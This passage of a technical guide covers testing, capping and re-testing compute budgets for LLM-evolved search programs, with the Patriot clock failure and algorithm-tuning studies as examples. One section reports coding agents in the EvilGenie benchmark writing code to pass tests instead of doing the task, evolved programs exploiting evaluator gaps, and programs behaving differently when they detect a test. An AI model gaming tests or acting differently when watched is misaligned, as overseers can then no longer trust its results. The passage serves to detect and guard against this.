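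In *The Use of Program Profiling for Software Maintenance*, Reps, Ball and colleagues (1997) developed a finer version of this check for the Year 2000 problem, the failure of programs that stored years as two digits. They ran a program on dates before and after 2000, kept everything else the same and compared the paths it took, or sequences of branches. They tried this on a file-transfer program to which they had added such a fault. The paths hardly varied among the years 1997 to 1999 or among 2000 to 2002, but they changed between the two groups.

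The paths a program takes can reveal faults that don't show up in a list of the lines it ran. In one example, a program calculates a customer's age in 2000 as 00 − 56 = −56, so it treats a college graduate as a child under 15. The line for children and the line for graduates had both run before, but never for the same customer. In a search program, the branch for a full table and the branch for a restart may each run during the evaluation, but never in the same iteration.

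Neither version finds every change. Reps and colleagues point out that a program can behave differently without taking a new path, for instance when the same lines handle larger numbers. One long run reaches only the branches that its input and seed lead to, so comparing several long runs is worthwhile. Coverage tools also slow programs down, so a run that uses one needs more time to reach a branch that depends on the number of iterations.

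A tester can reach some late branches faster by changing the conditions than by waiting. With a clock that runs 20 times as fast, line A starts after three seconds. With a table limit of 1,000 entries, line B fails in less than a second. These tests show whether a branch crashes, but not whether it helps a search that has really run for hours.

### Faults that grow with the length of a run

Memory growth is the best documented of these faults in LLM-written code. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) generated four web services, each in three programming languages. All 12 programs passed functional tests, then ran under a steady load for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in 11 of them. The increases were small. The fastest, 4.4 megabytes per hour, would take about five months to fill the test machine's 16 gigabytes. The researchers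 measured memory use across the whole machine, so the programs may not have caused all of the growth. Memory grew faster in the three human-written programs they tested for comparison.

They applied the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of measurements and checks whether the later one is higher more often than chance would explain. They estimated the growth rate as the median slope over those pairs. The same method works for a search program. A user can log the memory used by the program and any processes it starts, ignore the setup phase, and project the growth over the deployment budget. Growth of 3 megabytes per minute adds 5 megabytes in 100 seconds, but about 5 gigabytes in 28 hours.

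Disks fill in the same way. A program that writes 100 bytes to a log in each of 10,000 iterations per second produces 100 megabytes in 100 seconds and about 100 gigabytes in 28 hours. Temporary files can also accumulate. In one service that Santos and colleagues examined, files could stay on the disk whenever an image conversion failed. The signs are a growing directory and, later, write errors or a truncated result file. The user can test for this by running the program on a small disk partition and checking that it still returns its best solution when the partition is full. If the program saves each new best solution under a temporary name and then renames the file, a failed write won't damage the previous one.

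Rounding errors accumulate when a search updates its score by adding the effect of each change instead of recalculating the whole score. In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, each addition to a score near 1,000 can be wrong by up to 0.00003. If the errors vary randomly, their total is about 0.02 after a million additions and about 0.6 after a billion. If they all have the same sign, the total can reach 30 after only a million. Periodically calculating the full score and logging the difference reveals the accumulated error, and replacing the running score with the full one removes it.

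A counter overflows when it passes the largest number it can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 for a signed 32-bit counter. A program that performs a million iterations per second reaches that limit after 36 minutes. The counter may then jump to a large negative number, abruptly changing any setting the program calculates from it. Ordinary Python integers don't overflow, but those in C++ and in many numerical libraries do. The quickest test is to start the counter just below its maximum. Reps and colleagues did the equivalent with the Unix clock, which overflows in January 2038, and a calendar program printed December 1901 just after the overflow.

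Random-number generators produce a fixed sequence that eventually repeats. If a program draws ten million numbers per second, a generator with a sequence of 2³² numbers starts repeating after about seven minutes. Most modern generators have far longer sequences, but a program can still repeat itself by reusing seeds. Suppose a search restarts five times per second and uses the restart number modulo 1,000 as its seed. A 100-second evaluation runs 500 restarts, each with a different seed. After 200 seconds the seeds start to repeat, and if each restart begins from scratch, the program only produces the same final solutions again in the same order. Logging a short fingerprint of each restart's seed and result makes it possible to check for these duplicates.

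A search can stall because of these repeats or because its cooling schedule has frozen. The number of new candidates per minute helps to tell the causes apart, since it falls towards zero when a search repeats itself. The user can also save the best solution and restart the program from it with a new seed, empty tables and the clock at zero. If the score soon improves, something in the old run was blocking the search. If it doesn't, better solutions may be rare.

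The last fault is an outside solver that never returns. Suppose a program calls a solver 20 times in 100 seconds, and one call in 10,000 hangs. The chance of meeting a hanging call is 0.2% in a 100-second evaluation and 87% in a 28-hour run. When a call hangs, the program's log stops but its process stays alive. Replacing the solver with a dummy that never returns shows whether the program gives up after a reasonable time. The time limit should use elapsed time rather than processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, includes an experiment that limited processor time. GenProg responded by producing programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

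Many short runs avoid most of these faults because each run starts with empty memory and counters at zero. Short runs do not help if temporary files remain on the disk or every run uses the same seed.

### The Patriot failure of 1991

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence system in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The failure shows how an error too small to matter in a short run can disable a system in a long one, although the Patriot's software was neither an evolved program nor a search program. The US General Accounting Office investigated the failure and published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

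The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision. Each tenth of a second added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. The radar then looked for the missile in a limited region of the sky, called the range gate, and the clock error shifted this region away from the missile.

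| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Once a system had run for about 20 hours, an incoming missile would fall outside its range gate. The system at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, though its designers had expected it to move often and to operate for only a few hours at one location.

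Two weeks earlier, the Army had received data from Israel showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not make this calculation because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

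Restarting the system every few hours would have prevented the error, because each restart reset the clock to zero. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. Measuring the error at two or three times and extending the trend would have found it. Comparing which lines of code ran would have missed it, because the same lines ran in the first hour and the hundredth. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems in long runs.

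### The budget as a sign that a run is not a test

A program can usually read its time limit, so it could behave differently in a 100-second evaluation than in a longer run. Programs commonly come to depend on run length by accident. For example, a cooling schedule may follow the limit, or a constant may happen to suit the length of the test. In one experiment from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, small self-copying programs had to follow a trail without stepping past its end, which they could not sense. One evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. It would presumably have failed on a longer trail, but nothing in it distinguished a test from real use.

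Dependence is deliberate if a branch exists to make the program behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Evolution can favour such a branch without anyone intending it, but only if programs run under both conditions and gain from the difference. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how a researcher, Ofria, tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Outside the test, they copied themselves quickly and spread.

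In a loop such as AlphaEvolve's, programs gain an advantage only through their evaluation results. If every evaluation lasts 100 seconds, a branch for longer runs has no effect on selection, just like lines A and B. The risk is greater when the evaluator uses runs with different time limits. Suppose it scores each program over 100 seconds but checks memory use in a separate 10-second run. A program that builds a small table under the 10-second limit and a huge one under the 100-second limit passes the memory check and may score higher. Checking memory during the scored run removes this advantage.

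An LLM could also write such a branch even if evolution did not select for it. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy, some coding agents wrote code to pass the tests instead of doing the task. The known exploits in evolved programs also target the score. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which entries to keep in a language model's limited cache. Two kept every entry, because the evaluator did not check how many they kept.

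None of these sources reports an evolved program that used its time, memory or iteration limit to distinguish a test from real use. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because researchers seldom run evolved programs with limits other than those used in testing and could easily miss code that does this.

A user can look for code that depends on the test conditions by searching for conditions that compare the time limit with a particular number, or that read the machine's name or its number of processors. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second LLM agent inspects the code of each successful candidate for exploits and excludes suspicious ones from further evolution. A similar review could also check for conditions on the budget. The user can also run the program with limits of 95, 100 and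 105 seconds on several seeds. The average result should hardly change. If it is much better at 100 seconds than at the other two limits, the code probably depends on that number.

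## Setting and enforcing a hard compute cap

The simplest protection against untested behaviour is to cap the program's compute at the budget it was tested with until someone has tested it with more. Something outside the program should enforce the cap.

The tested budget is the compute the program used in testing, not the evaluator's timeout, and it varies between runs. If 20 runs each examined between 600,000 and 1,000,000 candidates, all 20 provide evidence about the first 600,000, but perhaps only one provides evidence about the last few thousand.

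### Choosing what to cap

A budget has several components, and a limit on one of them leaves the others free.

| Capped quantity | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | how long the user waits | a larger machine does more search in the same time, a busy one less |
| Processor time | computation on the local processors | a sleeping or waiting program uses none, and a faster processor does more per second |
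| Iterations | the length of a loop or schedule | a single iteration can contain any amount of work |
| Candidates examined | how many chances the search has to find an error in the score | the counter can miss candidates that the program scores in its own code |
| Solver or model calls | the use of outside services | one call can last for hours |
| Memory | the size of tables, beams and populations | the program may crash and lose its result |
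| Processes | how much runs in parallel | a few processes can still run indefinitely |

Which limit matters most depends on why the run is capped. It is the number of candidates if the score may contain a rare flaw, and elapsed time if a branch in the code starts after 60 seconds. It is reasonable to cap candidates at the tested number, set a wall-clock limit to catch runs that hang, and use the same memory and number of processes as in the evaluation.

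Small differences between machines don't affect counts of work units such as candidates or search steps. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes an experiment in which two tuners ran the same solver on the same problems, but one gave the solver the full path to the input file and the other gave it a shorter, relative path. The number of search steps was the same, but running times differed by up to 20% because the length of the path changed how the solver's data was laid out in memory.

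A candidate counter works best in fixed scoring code that the evolved program has to call. This works badly if the program updates its score incrementally, since it may then examine thousands of candidates between calls. In that case the user can count iterations of the innermost loop, or fall back on processor time. Eggensperger and colleagues add that any substitute for running time has to correlate well with it. The user can check this by logging both in a few runs.

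### The same time limit on a larger machine

Suppose the evaluator ran a program for 100 seconds on one core, and the program examined 10,000 candidates per second. The limit allowed

100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 candidates.

A user then runs the program with the same 100-second limit on a machine with 16 cores, each twice as fast. If the program can use all of them, the limit allows up to

100 × 16 × 20,000 = 32,000,000 candidates.

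The search may be up to 32 times as large under the same time limit, though the actual increase will be somewhat smaller because the cores share memory and have to divide the work. If one candidate in ten million exploits a flaw in the score, a 32-fold increase raises the chance of finding at least one from about 10% to 96%.

A limit of 100 seconds of processor time, summed over all cores, removes the factor of 16 but not the factor of two, so the program can still examine two million candidates. A cap of one million candidates removes both factors, and the 16-core run can then end after about three seconds.

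Stopping this early causes a different problem if the program reads the clock. In the annealing example, the temperature is still about 8 after three seconds, and the program accepts 88% of changes that lower the score by 1. The candidate cap would stop the search while its current solution is close to random. The user can avoid this by replacing the program's clock with a counter that advances by one second for every 10,000 candidates. On one of the faster cores, the program then completes the cooling schedule in 50 real seconds.

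A program that won its evaluation on one kind of machine may also be the wrong choice on another, even with the same time limit. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three solvers for logical formulas on Amazon cloud machines and on their own cluster, and compared average running times, with a penalty for unsolved problems. A version of MiniSat was faster than Clasp on the cloud machines, averaging 187 against 215, but slower on the cluster, averaging 205 against 193. The researchers caution that the exact figures might change if the experiment were repeated, but MiniSat also came last of the three when they ran the cloud-tuned settings on the cluster.

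### Calls that continue one another

A cap on each call does not limit the total compute used by a chain of calls. If a user runs a program 50 times for 100 seconds each, and each call starts from the previous call's best solution, the calls form a single 5,000-second search. At 10,000 candidates per second, that search examines 50 million candidates, although no call exceeds its cap of one million.

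Commercial solvers have the same gap. CPLEX, IBM's solver for optimization problems, applies its time limit to each call separately. IBM's *optimizer time limit in seconds* gives an example in which two calls with a 10-second limit can take 20 seconds in total. An evolved program that calls the solver 50 times could use 500 seconds under that limit.

Calls are part of one search if state passes between them. That state can be the best solution, a population, a table of visited solutions, a temperature or a file the program left on disk. In the earlier example of a function checked at only 11 points, the test stopped after 800 changes, and every change after the first 1,000 produced an invalid function. Two chained calls of 800 changes each would end with an invalid function, even though neither call made more changes than the test did.

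If the calls are independent, with different seeds and no shared state, each one behaves as it did in the evaluation. But a user who keeps the highest-scoring of 50 results has selected from 50 million candidates. This is harmless if the score is exact; otherwise, the total number of candidates needs a cap too.

A cap on a whole chain of calls needs a record that lasts from one call to the next. A supervising program, which starts and stops the search, can keep the remaining budget in a file that the search cannot change. Before each call, the supervising program subtracts that call's full allowance, and afterwards it adds back what the call did not use. A crash then can't reset the count, and automatic retries use up budget like any other call. Starting each call in an empty directory also keeps it from using files left by earlier calls.

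Splitting the tested 100 seconds among 50 calls stays within the cap but gives each call only two seconds. The evaluator never tested two-second runs, so a single 100-second call is usually better. If the evaluator scored a chain of heuristics, the tested budget applies to the whole chain, run in the same order from the same starting construction.

### Programs that run past their limits

A program can exceed a limit passed to it. Tuners run other programs thousands of times with limits on each run, so their users have seen limits fail in many ways. Eggensperger and colleagues list solvers that exceeded their time or memory limits, rounded fractional time limits down (even to zero) and reported wrong running times, some of them negative. They found such bugs even in commercial solvers that had taken dozens of person-years to develop.

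The code that stops a program can also fail. In one published comparison of two tuners, the researchers started each solver through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. When time ran out, their code killed only the shell, and the solver kept running, sometimes for days, until it had solved its problem. When Eggensperger and colleagues tried to reproduce the comparison, these solvers accumulated until their 16-core machine became unreachable.

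They then measured the effect with a different solver. They ran a tuner 80 times with code that stopped the solver properly and 80 times with code that did not, on five 16-core machines with a two-day limit. At first both versions performed equally well. After two days, the runs with the broken code had ended on only one of the five machines. A day later, three of the other four machines were still frozen and the last was unreachable.

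A short trial with a well-behaved program would not have revealed this fault. A better trial uses a dummy program that loops forever, starts a second copy of itself and catches every signal it can. If any part of it is still running after the limit, the cap does not work.

### Enforcing the cap from outside

A counter inside the program is still useful. A line such as `if examined >= 1_000_000: return best` stops the search cleanly and returns the best result so far. But the program checks the counter only once per loop iteration, so a solver call that hangs prevents the check from running. If the line is in evolved code, an LLM may also have changed or removed it. The program therefore needs a second limit that its own code can't extend.

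The simplest version is a supervising program with a timer:

```python
p = Popen(["python", "evolved.py"], start_new_session=True)
try:
    p.wait(timeout=105)
except TimeoutExpired:
    killpg(p.pid, SIGKILL)
    p.wait()
```

This starts the search without a shell, in a new process group that its child processes normally join, and kills the whole group after 105 seconds. But a child process can leave the group by starting a new one. Eggensperger and colleagues use runsolver, a tool that follows the tree of processes and ends them from the bottom up, but they note that a program can bypass it by forking itself or starting a process on another machine.

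The operating system offers stronger limits. According to the Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)*, each resource has a soft limit, which the system enforces, and a hard limit, which is the highest value the soft limit can take. An ordinary process can raise its soft limit but not its hard limit. A process with administrator rights can raise both, so the search should run under an ordinary account.

Setting the soft limit on processor time below the hard limit can give a program time to save its best solution. At the soft limit, Linux sends the program a signal, which ends it unless its code catches the signal. If the program keeps running, Linux repeats the signal every second of processor time until the hard limit, then kills it. With a soft limit of 95 seconds and a hard limit of 100, the program has five seconds of processor time to save and exit. The wall-clock timer is still necessary because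 a sleeping program uses no processor time and so reaches neither limit.

These limits apply to each process separately, and each child process inherits them. All the threads of one process share its 100 seconds, so 16 busy threads use them up in about six seconds of elapsed time. But 16 child processes get 100 seconds each, or 1,600 in total, and a memory limit of 2 gigabytes lets them use 32 gigabytes together. The limit on the number of processes instead covers all processes and threads of a user account, so other programs under the same account also count toward it. It has no effect on administrators.

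*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes how Linux places every process in a control group, or cgroup, and every new process in its parent's group. A limit on a group applies to the combined use of all its processes, including those in any groups inside it. The limit holds only if the program has no permission to change the group's settings. Control groups can limit total memory and the number of processes, but they limit only the rate of processor use, such as two cores' worth at a time, not the total over a run.

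The mechanisms work together in this order:

1. The supervising program creates a control group with the memory, number of processes and processor share that the program had in the evaluation.
2. It starts the search in this group, under an ordinary account, with soft and hard limits on processor time.
3. It starts a wall-clock timer and, if the counter is outside the evolved code, checks the number of candidates.
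4. When the search ends or reaches a limit, it kills every process left in the group.
5. It checks that the group is empty, which Linux shows in a file belonging to the group.

None of this limits work on other machines, such as calls to a remote solver or a language model. The user can block the program's network access, or route its calls through a small service that counts them and rejects any beyond the number used in testing.

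### Limits measured in work

Some systems can stop a program after a fixed amount of computation without a counter in the program's code. One is WebAssembly, a portable format for programs that run in isolation from the rest of the machine. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways to stop a program in that WebAssembly runtime. With "fuel", the program receives a set number of units and uses them up as it executes instructions, so with the same fuel it always stops at the same point, unless something else in it varies between runs. With "epochs", the runtime stops the program after a period of real time, so the stopping point varies.

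Epochs slow programs down by around 10%, and fuel slows them down more. A program that examined a million candidates in 100 seconds outside WebAssembly would examine about 910,000 in the same time under epochs. Fuel also needs a starting amount, which the user can find by rerunning the evaluation in Wasmtime and logging how much fuel it uses. Fuel does not limit memory, and a request for more memory can fail unpredictably. To prevent this, Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests allocating the maximum memory before the program starts.

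Commercial solvers have their own work units. According to Gurobi's *WorkLimit*, one Gurobi unit corresponds very roughly to one second on a single thread. With the same hardware and settings, a given limit stops the same problem at exactly the same point every time. CPLEX counts "ticks", and the number per second depends on the hardware, the software and the current load. In an example from IBM's *deterministic time limit*, CPLEX used about 1,996 ticks in 2.81 seconds. FICO's *WORKLIMIT* describes Xpress's work units as independent of hardware, although whether a search is exactly reproducible also depends on another setting.

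An evolved program can do substantial work that these limits don't count. CPLEX lets users add callbacks, which are their own code that runs during the search, but its ticks exclude the time spent in them. If evolution puts a local search into a callback, that search has no limit. In Gurobi, a callback can change the solver's time and work limits during a run, as Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* explains. Gurobi may also stop well after it reaches a limit, because it checks only at certain points. Work limits make solver calls more reproducible, but a hard cap has to be enforced from outside the program.

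### What happens at the limit

A program that stops without a result wastes its whole budget. If it saves each new best solution as it runs, the supervising program can return the last one saved, even if the search was killed. The supervising program should first check that solution with code that isn't part of the evolved program.

A 2012 case reported by Eggensperger and colleagues shows why the check is necessary. A tuner found settings that seemed to make the solver Glucose faster than any other, but the settings triggered a bug that made Glucose output "unsolvable" for some solvable problems. When the researchers repeated the tuning, such settings appeared after 300 to 3,000 seconds.

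It helps to save several solutions, because an earlier one may be valid even if the last is not. If there is no valid solution, the supervising program needs a fallback. For delivery routes, this could be the tour that always goes to the nearest unvisited stop. For a chained search, it could be the starting construction. Calculating and checking the fallback before the search begins ensures that it is available when the limit is reached. Some tasks have no safe fallback, and for those a clear error message is better than an unchecked result.

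Memory limits need particular care because similar settings can have different effects. If a program exceeds Gurobi's *MemLimit*, it stops with an error and the user can't retrieve any solution. With *SoftMemLimit*, the solver stops in an orderly way and keeps its solution, but memory use may exceed the limit between checks. Gurobi suggests setting the soft limit a few gigabytes below the available memory. On a machine with 32 gigabytes, a soft limit of 28 would leave the solver some room to stop.

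A contract algorithm should receive the same time limit it had in the evaluation, and the outside limit should be slightly later. The timer above therefore allows 105 seconds for a program with a 100-second limit.

Each result should include the reason the run ended, such as reaching the candidate cap, running out of time or using the fallback. Otherwise a user can't tell a complete search from one that hung after ten candidates and returned the first solution it had saved.

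### What the cap costs

A cap gives up whatever improvement a longer run would have brought. In the earlier delivery example, capping program A at 100 seconds instead of 10,000 lengthens its routes by about 5% of the shortest possible length. If the shortest possible routes total 2,000 kilometres per day, the cap adds about 100 kilometres per day. A loss of this size may justify testing the program at a larger budget and raising the cap, but the user doesn't know the loss until someone has made longer runs.

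A time limit also makes results depend on what else the machine is doing. If other jobs take half the processor's time, a 100-second run examines 500,000 candidates instead of a million. According to IBM, two identical CPLEX runs with a time limit can give different results even on an otherwise idle machine, because the measured time varies slightly.

When Eggensperger and colleagues ran hundreds of tuning experiments at once, all writing to a shared file system, some runs took 100 times as long as usual. On another cluster, some took 200 times as long, and runs that normally finished in less than a second hung for minutes. The researchers had made their files read-only, so Python could not store its compiled code and had to recompile it on every call. Under such conditions, a wall-clock limit would stop many searches before they had made much progress.

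To avoid these delays, Eggensperger and colleagues recommend writing temporary files to a local disk and measuring processor time. They also treat a wall-clock time far above the processor time as a sign that something is wrong. A cap on candidates keeps the amount of search constant, but the waiting time varies. If the million candidates used in testing usually take 100 seconds, a wall-clock limit of 300 seconds allows for slowdowns on a busy machine and still stops a run that hangs.

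### New inputs under the same cap

A program can behave differently on different input, even within its tested budget. Suppose an evolved program uses 2-opt to improve tours and the evaluator tested it on 50 cities. There are 1,175 ways to exchange two links in such a tour, so a cap of one million candidates allows about 850 passes through them. With 5,000 cities there are about 12.5 million ways, so the same cap covers only 8% of one pass, and any code that runs after the first pass never starts. A table of distances between all pairs of cities, at 8 bytes per entry, also grows from 20 kilobytes to 200 megabytes.

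The tuning study shows how much transfer to new inputs can vary. For one solver on a uniform set of problems, settings ranked almost the same on the training problems as on new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Another solver was tuned only on problems that reference solvers could solve in time and then tested on problems they could not. The correlation between the tuned settings' results on those two sets was 0.15. The study covered tuned settings rather than evolved programs, but the evaluator's inputs limit what its scores show in the same way. The cap should therefore specify the sizes and types of input the evaluator used, so that the supervising program can send anything outside that range to the fallback.

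A cap does not prevent errors that already occur within the tested budget, even on familiar inputs. If a flaw in the score affects 1% of runs at that budget, a company that does 500 capped runs can expect about five bad results.

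## Testing the program again at the deployment budget

Before raising a program's compute limit, a user has to test the program at the higher limit. Suppose an evaluator scored a program with a limit of 100 seconds, and the user wants to let it run for 3,000. The test should show whether longer runs give results with a higher true value, and how often those runs fail. It should also include other programs, because one of them may make better use of the 3,000 seconds.

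### The steps in order

1. Fix the deployment budget, including the memory, the number of processes and the type of machine.
2. Choose the budgets to test, from the evaluation budget to some way past the deployment budget.
3. Collect problem instances that the evolutionary loop never used, of the sizes and types the program will get in use.
4. Choose the random seeds and the other programs that will run on the same instances.
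5. Write down the pass rule.
6. Run the programs, and record the score, the independent measure, the resources used and the reason each run ended.
7. Apply the rule.

Other resources often change with the time limit. For tuning runs, Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* recommend a 16-megabyte hash table for games with 20 seconds per player and a 64-megabyte one for games with 60 seconds. Testing the longer limit with the smaller table would measure a setup that nobody intends to use. The guidelines also ask contributors to confirm speed improvements on different machines, because a change that makes the program faster on one can make it slower on another.

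For a deployment budget of 3,000 seconds, suitable time limits are 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 seconds. Each is about three times the one before because most searches improve more slowly the longer they run. The 10,000-second run shows whether results get worse soon after the deployment budget. If they do, a 3,000-second run on a faster machine could also give worse results, since it would do more computation in the same time.

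The test instances have to be new because evolution selected the program for its results on the old ones. If a user repairs the program after a failed test, the next test also needs new instances, because the repairs may work only on the instances that exposed the fault.

With 200 runs per budget, using more instances usually helps more than using more seeds per instance. If results have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between instances and 1 between seeds, the mean over 20 instances with 10 seeds each has a standard error of √(4/20 + 1/200) = 0.45 points. With 100 instances and two seeds each, the standard error is 0.21 points. Running several seeds per instance still helps distinguish an unlucky run from an instance that the program always handles badly.

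The other programs should include a few runners-up from the experiment's archive and a standard hand-written method, such as 2-opt with random restarts. Another baseline, which needs no new code, is the best result from 30 runs of the same program for 100 seconds each. If one long run can't beat that result on the independent measure, the user has little reason to allow long runs.

A pass rule for this test could require all of the following:

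- No run of up to 3,000 seconds crashes or returns an invalid result.
- The independent measure is better at 3,000 seconds than at 100, by an amount that justifies the extra computation.
- The long run does better than 30 short runs, and no runner-up does significantly better.
- The independent measure is not clearly worse at 10,000 seconds than at 3,000.

A user who chooses the budget after seeing the results can pick one at which the program looks good. If extra time has no effect and each of five independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, at least one will show an improvement in about 23% of tests.

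### What the test costs

With 20 instances and 10 seeds, each budget takes 200 runs:

| Time limit | Processor-hours for 200 runs |
|---|---|
| 100 s | 5.6 |
| 300 s | 16.7 |
| 1,000 s | 55.6 |
| 3,000 s | 166.7 |
| 10,000 s | 555.6 |
| Total | 800 |

A contract algorithm needs all 800 hours. For an interruptible program, the 10,000-second runs also provide the earlier points, so it needs only about 556 hours. On a machine with 16 cores, the contract algorithm takes about 50 hours and the interruptible program about 35, as long as parallel runs don't slow each other down.

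Each additional program takes as many hours to test as the first. Testing one runner-up and one standard method alongside the evolved program takes 2,400 hours if all three are contract algorithms. The baseline of 30 short runs takes about 167 hours.

Tests at the largest limit, 10,000 seconds, take up most of the time. Without them, the contract version takes 244 hours and the interruptible version 167. The user could then test only a few instances at that limit, which would still reveal a common failure but not a rare one.

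### What 200 runs without a failure establish

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that 200 runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. For other numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*:

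| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 1.5% may still be too high. A company that makes 500 runs could get seven bad results from a program that passed the test. If one of the 200 runs fails, the bound rises to about 2.35%, so a single failure gives the user a case to investigate but doesn't prove that the program is much worse than expected.

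The calculation assumes 200 independent runs, but runs on 20 instances with 10 seeds each may not be independent. Some failures depend only on the instance, as when a large input overflows a table with every seed. The test has only 20 independent cases for such failures, so the bound is 13.9%. Testing 200 instances with one seed each takes the same compute and gives a bound of 1.5%, whether or not the failure depends on the seed.

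The bound also applies only to the tested budget. Suppose all 200 runs lasted 100 seconds and the program draws candidates independently, as in the earlier example of a rare flaw. A 3,000-second run draws as many candidates as 30 short ones, so the upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(30/200) = 0.36.

The same 200 successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 36% at 3,000 seconds. This limit is too low if the search climbs towards the flaw or if a faulty branch starts only after 100 seconds. A run also counts as a success only if the independent measure can detect the failure.

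### Selecting on harder cases than the tuner used

Algorithm tuning provides a large experiment on choosing programs under easier conditions than they will face. Styles, Hoos and Müller (2012), in *Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, first worked with LKH, a program that searches for short tours through many cities. Its default settings could take hours on instances with several thousand cities. The tuner they used, ParamILS, needs thousands of runs to find good settings, so one experiment on instances that large could have taken a year. They therefore tuned LKH on instances with 200 to 1,500 cities, which the default settings solved in less than a minute.

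Styles and colleagues ran the tuner 300 times for 24 hours each and tested all the resulting settings on 3,192 hard instances with up to 6,000 cities. They measured the time LKH took to reach a target tour length, with a large penalty for runs that missed it. They then simulated smaller experiments by drawing repeatedly from the 300 results. In each simulated experiment, a user makes a few tuning runs and keeps the settings that do best on the easy instances.

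With 10 tuning runs, the chosen settings gave LKH a median speedup of 2.78 over its default settings on the easy instances. On the hard instances the median speedup was 0.82, so LKH was slower than with its defaults. With 50 tuning runs, the speedup rose to 4.09 on the easy instances but fell to 0.67 on the hard ones. Each extra run was another chance to find settings that did very well on easy instances and badly on hard ones, and the selection favoured those settings.

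The tuner had also found good settings. The best of the 300 made LKH 3.19 times as fast on the hard instances, but choosing by performance on the easy ones was unlikely to pick them. Styles and colleagues therefore still tuned on the easy instances but chose among the results by performance on intermediate ones, each of which took LKH 350 to 580 seconds with its default settings. The median speedup on the hard instances was then 1.29 with 10 tuning runs and 1.71 with 50.

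They repeated the comparison with CPLEX and with Fuego, a program that plays Go by simulating many random continuations of a game, called playouts. They also tried using the intermediate cases for both tuning and selection. At the largest processor time they compared for each task, the median results on the hard cases were:

| Task | Tune and select on easy | Tune on easy, select on intermediate | Tune and select on intermediate |
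|---|---|---|---|
| LKH, speedup | 0.61 | 1.71 | 0.97 |
| CPLEX, speedup | 2.36 | 2.64 | 1.98 |
| Fuego as Black, relative win rate | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Fuego as White, relative win rate | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

A value of 1 means the settings are as good as the default. For the same processor time, selecting on intermediate cases gave results 4% to 180% better than selecting on easy ones. The smallest gain was for Fuego as Black with 50 days of processor time, and the largest was for LKH with 100 days. Using intermediate cases for tuning as well as selection usually did worse, presumably because the tuner could try fewer settings in the same time.

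In the LKH and CPLEX experiments, harder instances also needed longer runs, so the results don't show whether difficulty or run length changed the ranking. The Fuego experiment is closer to what happens when a user gives a program more compute, because the board size stayed at 7 × 7 while the number of playouts rose from 10,000 in the easy setting to 100,000 in the intermediate one and 300,000 in the final test. The chosen settings still differed in quality, which suggests that more search alone can change which settings are best.

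Noise may explain part of that result. With 10,000 playouts, the best settings for Black won only 4% more often than the default, a difference of about two percentage points. Styles and colleagues selected settings using 1,000 games, which gives the win rate a standard error of about 1.6 points, so selection with few playouts partly favored settings whose results were lucky.

The experiment suggests evolving many candidate programs with short evaluations, then using longer runs to choose among them. Running ten archived programs for 1,000 seconds on each of 20 instances takes about 56 processor-hours, and it can identify a better program than the first choice before the full test begins.

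Styles and Hoos later made the selection faster in *Using Racing to Automatically Configure Algorithms for Scaling Performance*. They tested the tuned settings on intermediate instances, from easiest to hardest, and dropped those that were significantly worse than the current best, so only a few settings went through the slowest tests. This gave results up to 25% better in the same time, or equally good results in up to 45% less time.

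Styles and Hoos tested whether a lead was significant by randomly swapping the two settings' results on each instance, recalculating the ratio of their averages, and repeating this 100,000 times. If few of the shuffled results show a lead as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. A user can compare an evolved program with its runners-up in the same way, but each comparison needs a stricter threshold if there are several. The simple correction that Styles and Hoos used sets each threshold at 3.3% for three comparisons and an overall error rate of 10%.

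When racing evolved programs through increasing time limits, a user who drops a program because it is behind after 100 seconds repeats the evaluator's mistake of judging slow-starting programs too early. It is safer to start the race at 1,000 seconds, or to drop only programs whose curves have already flattened.

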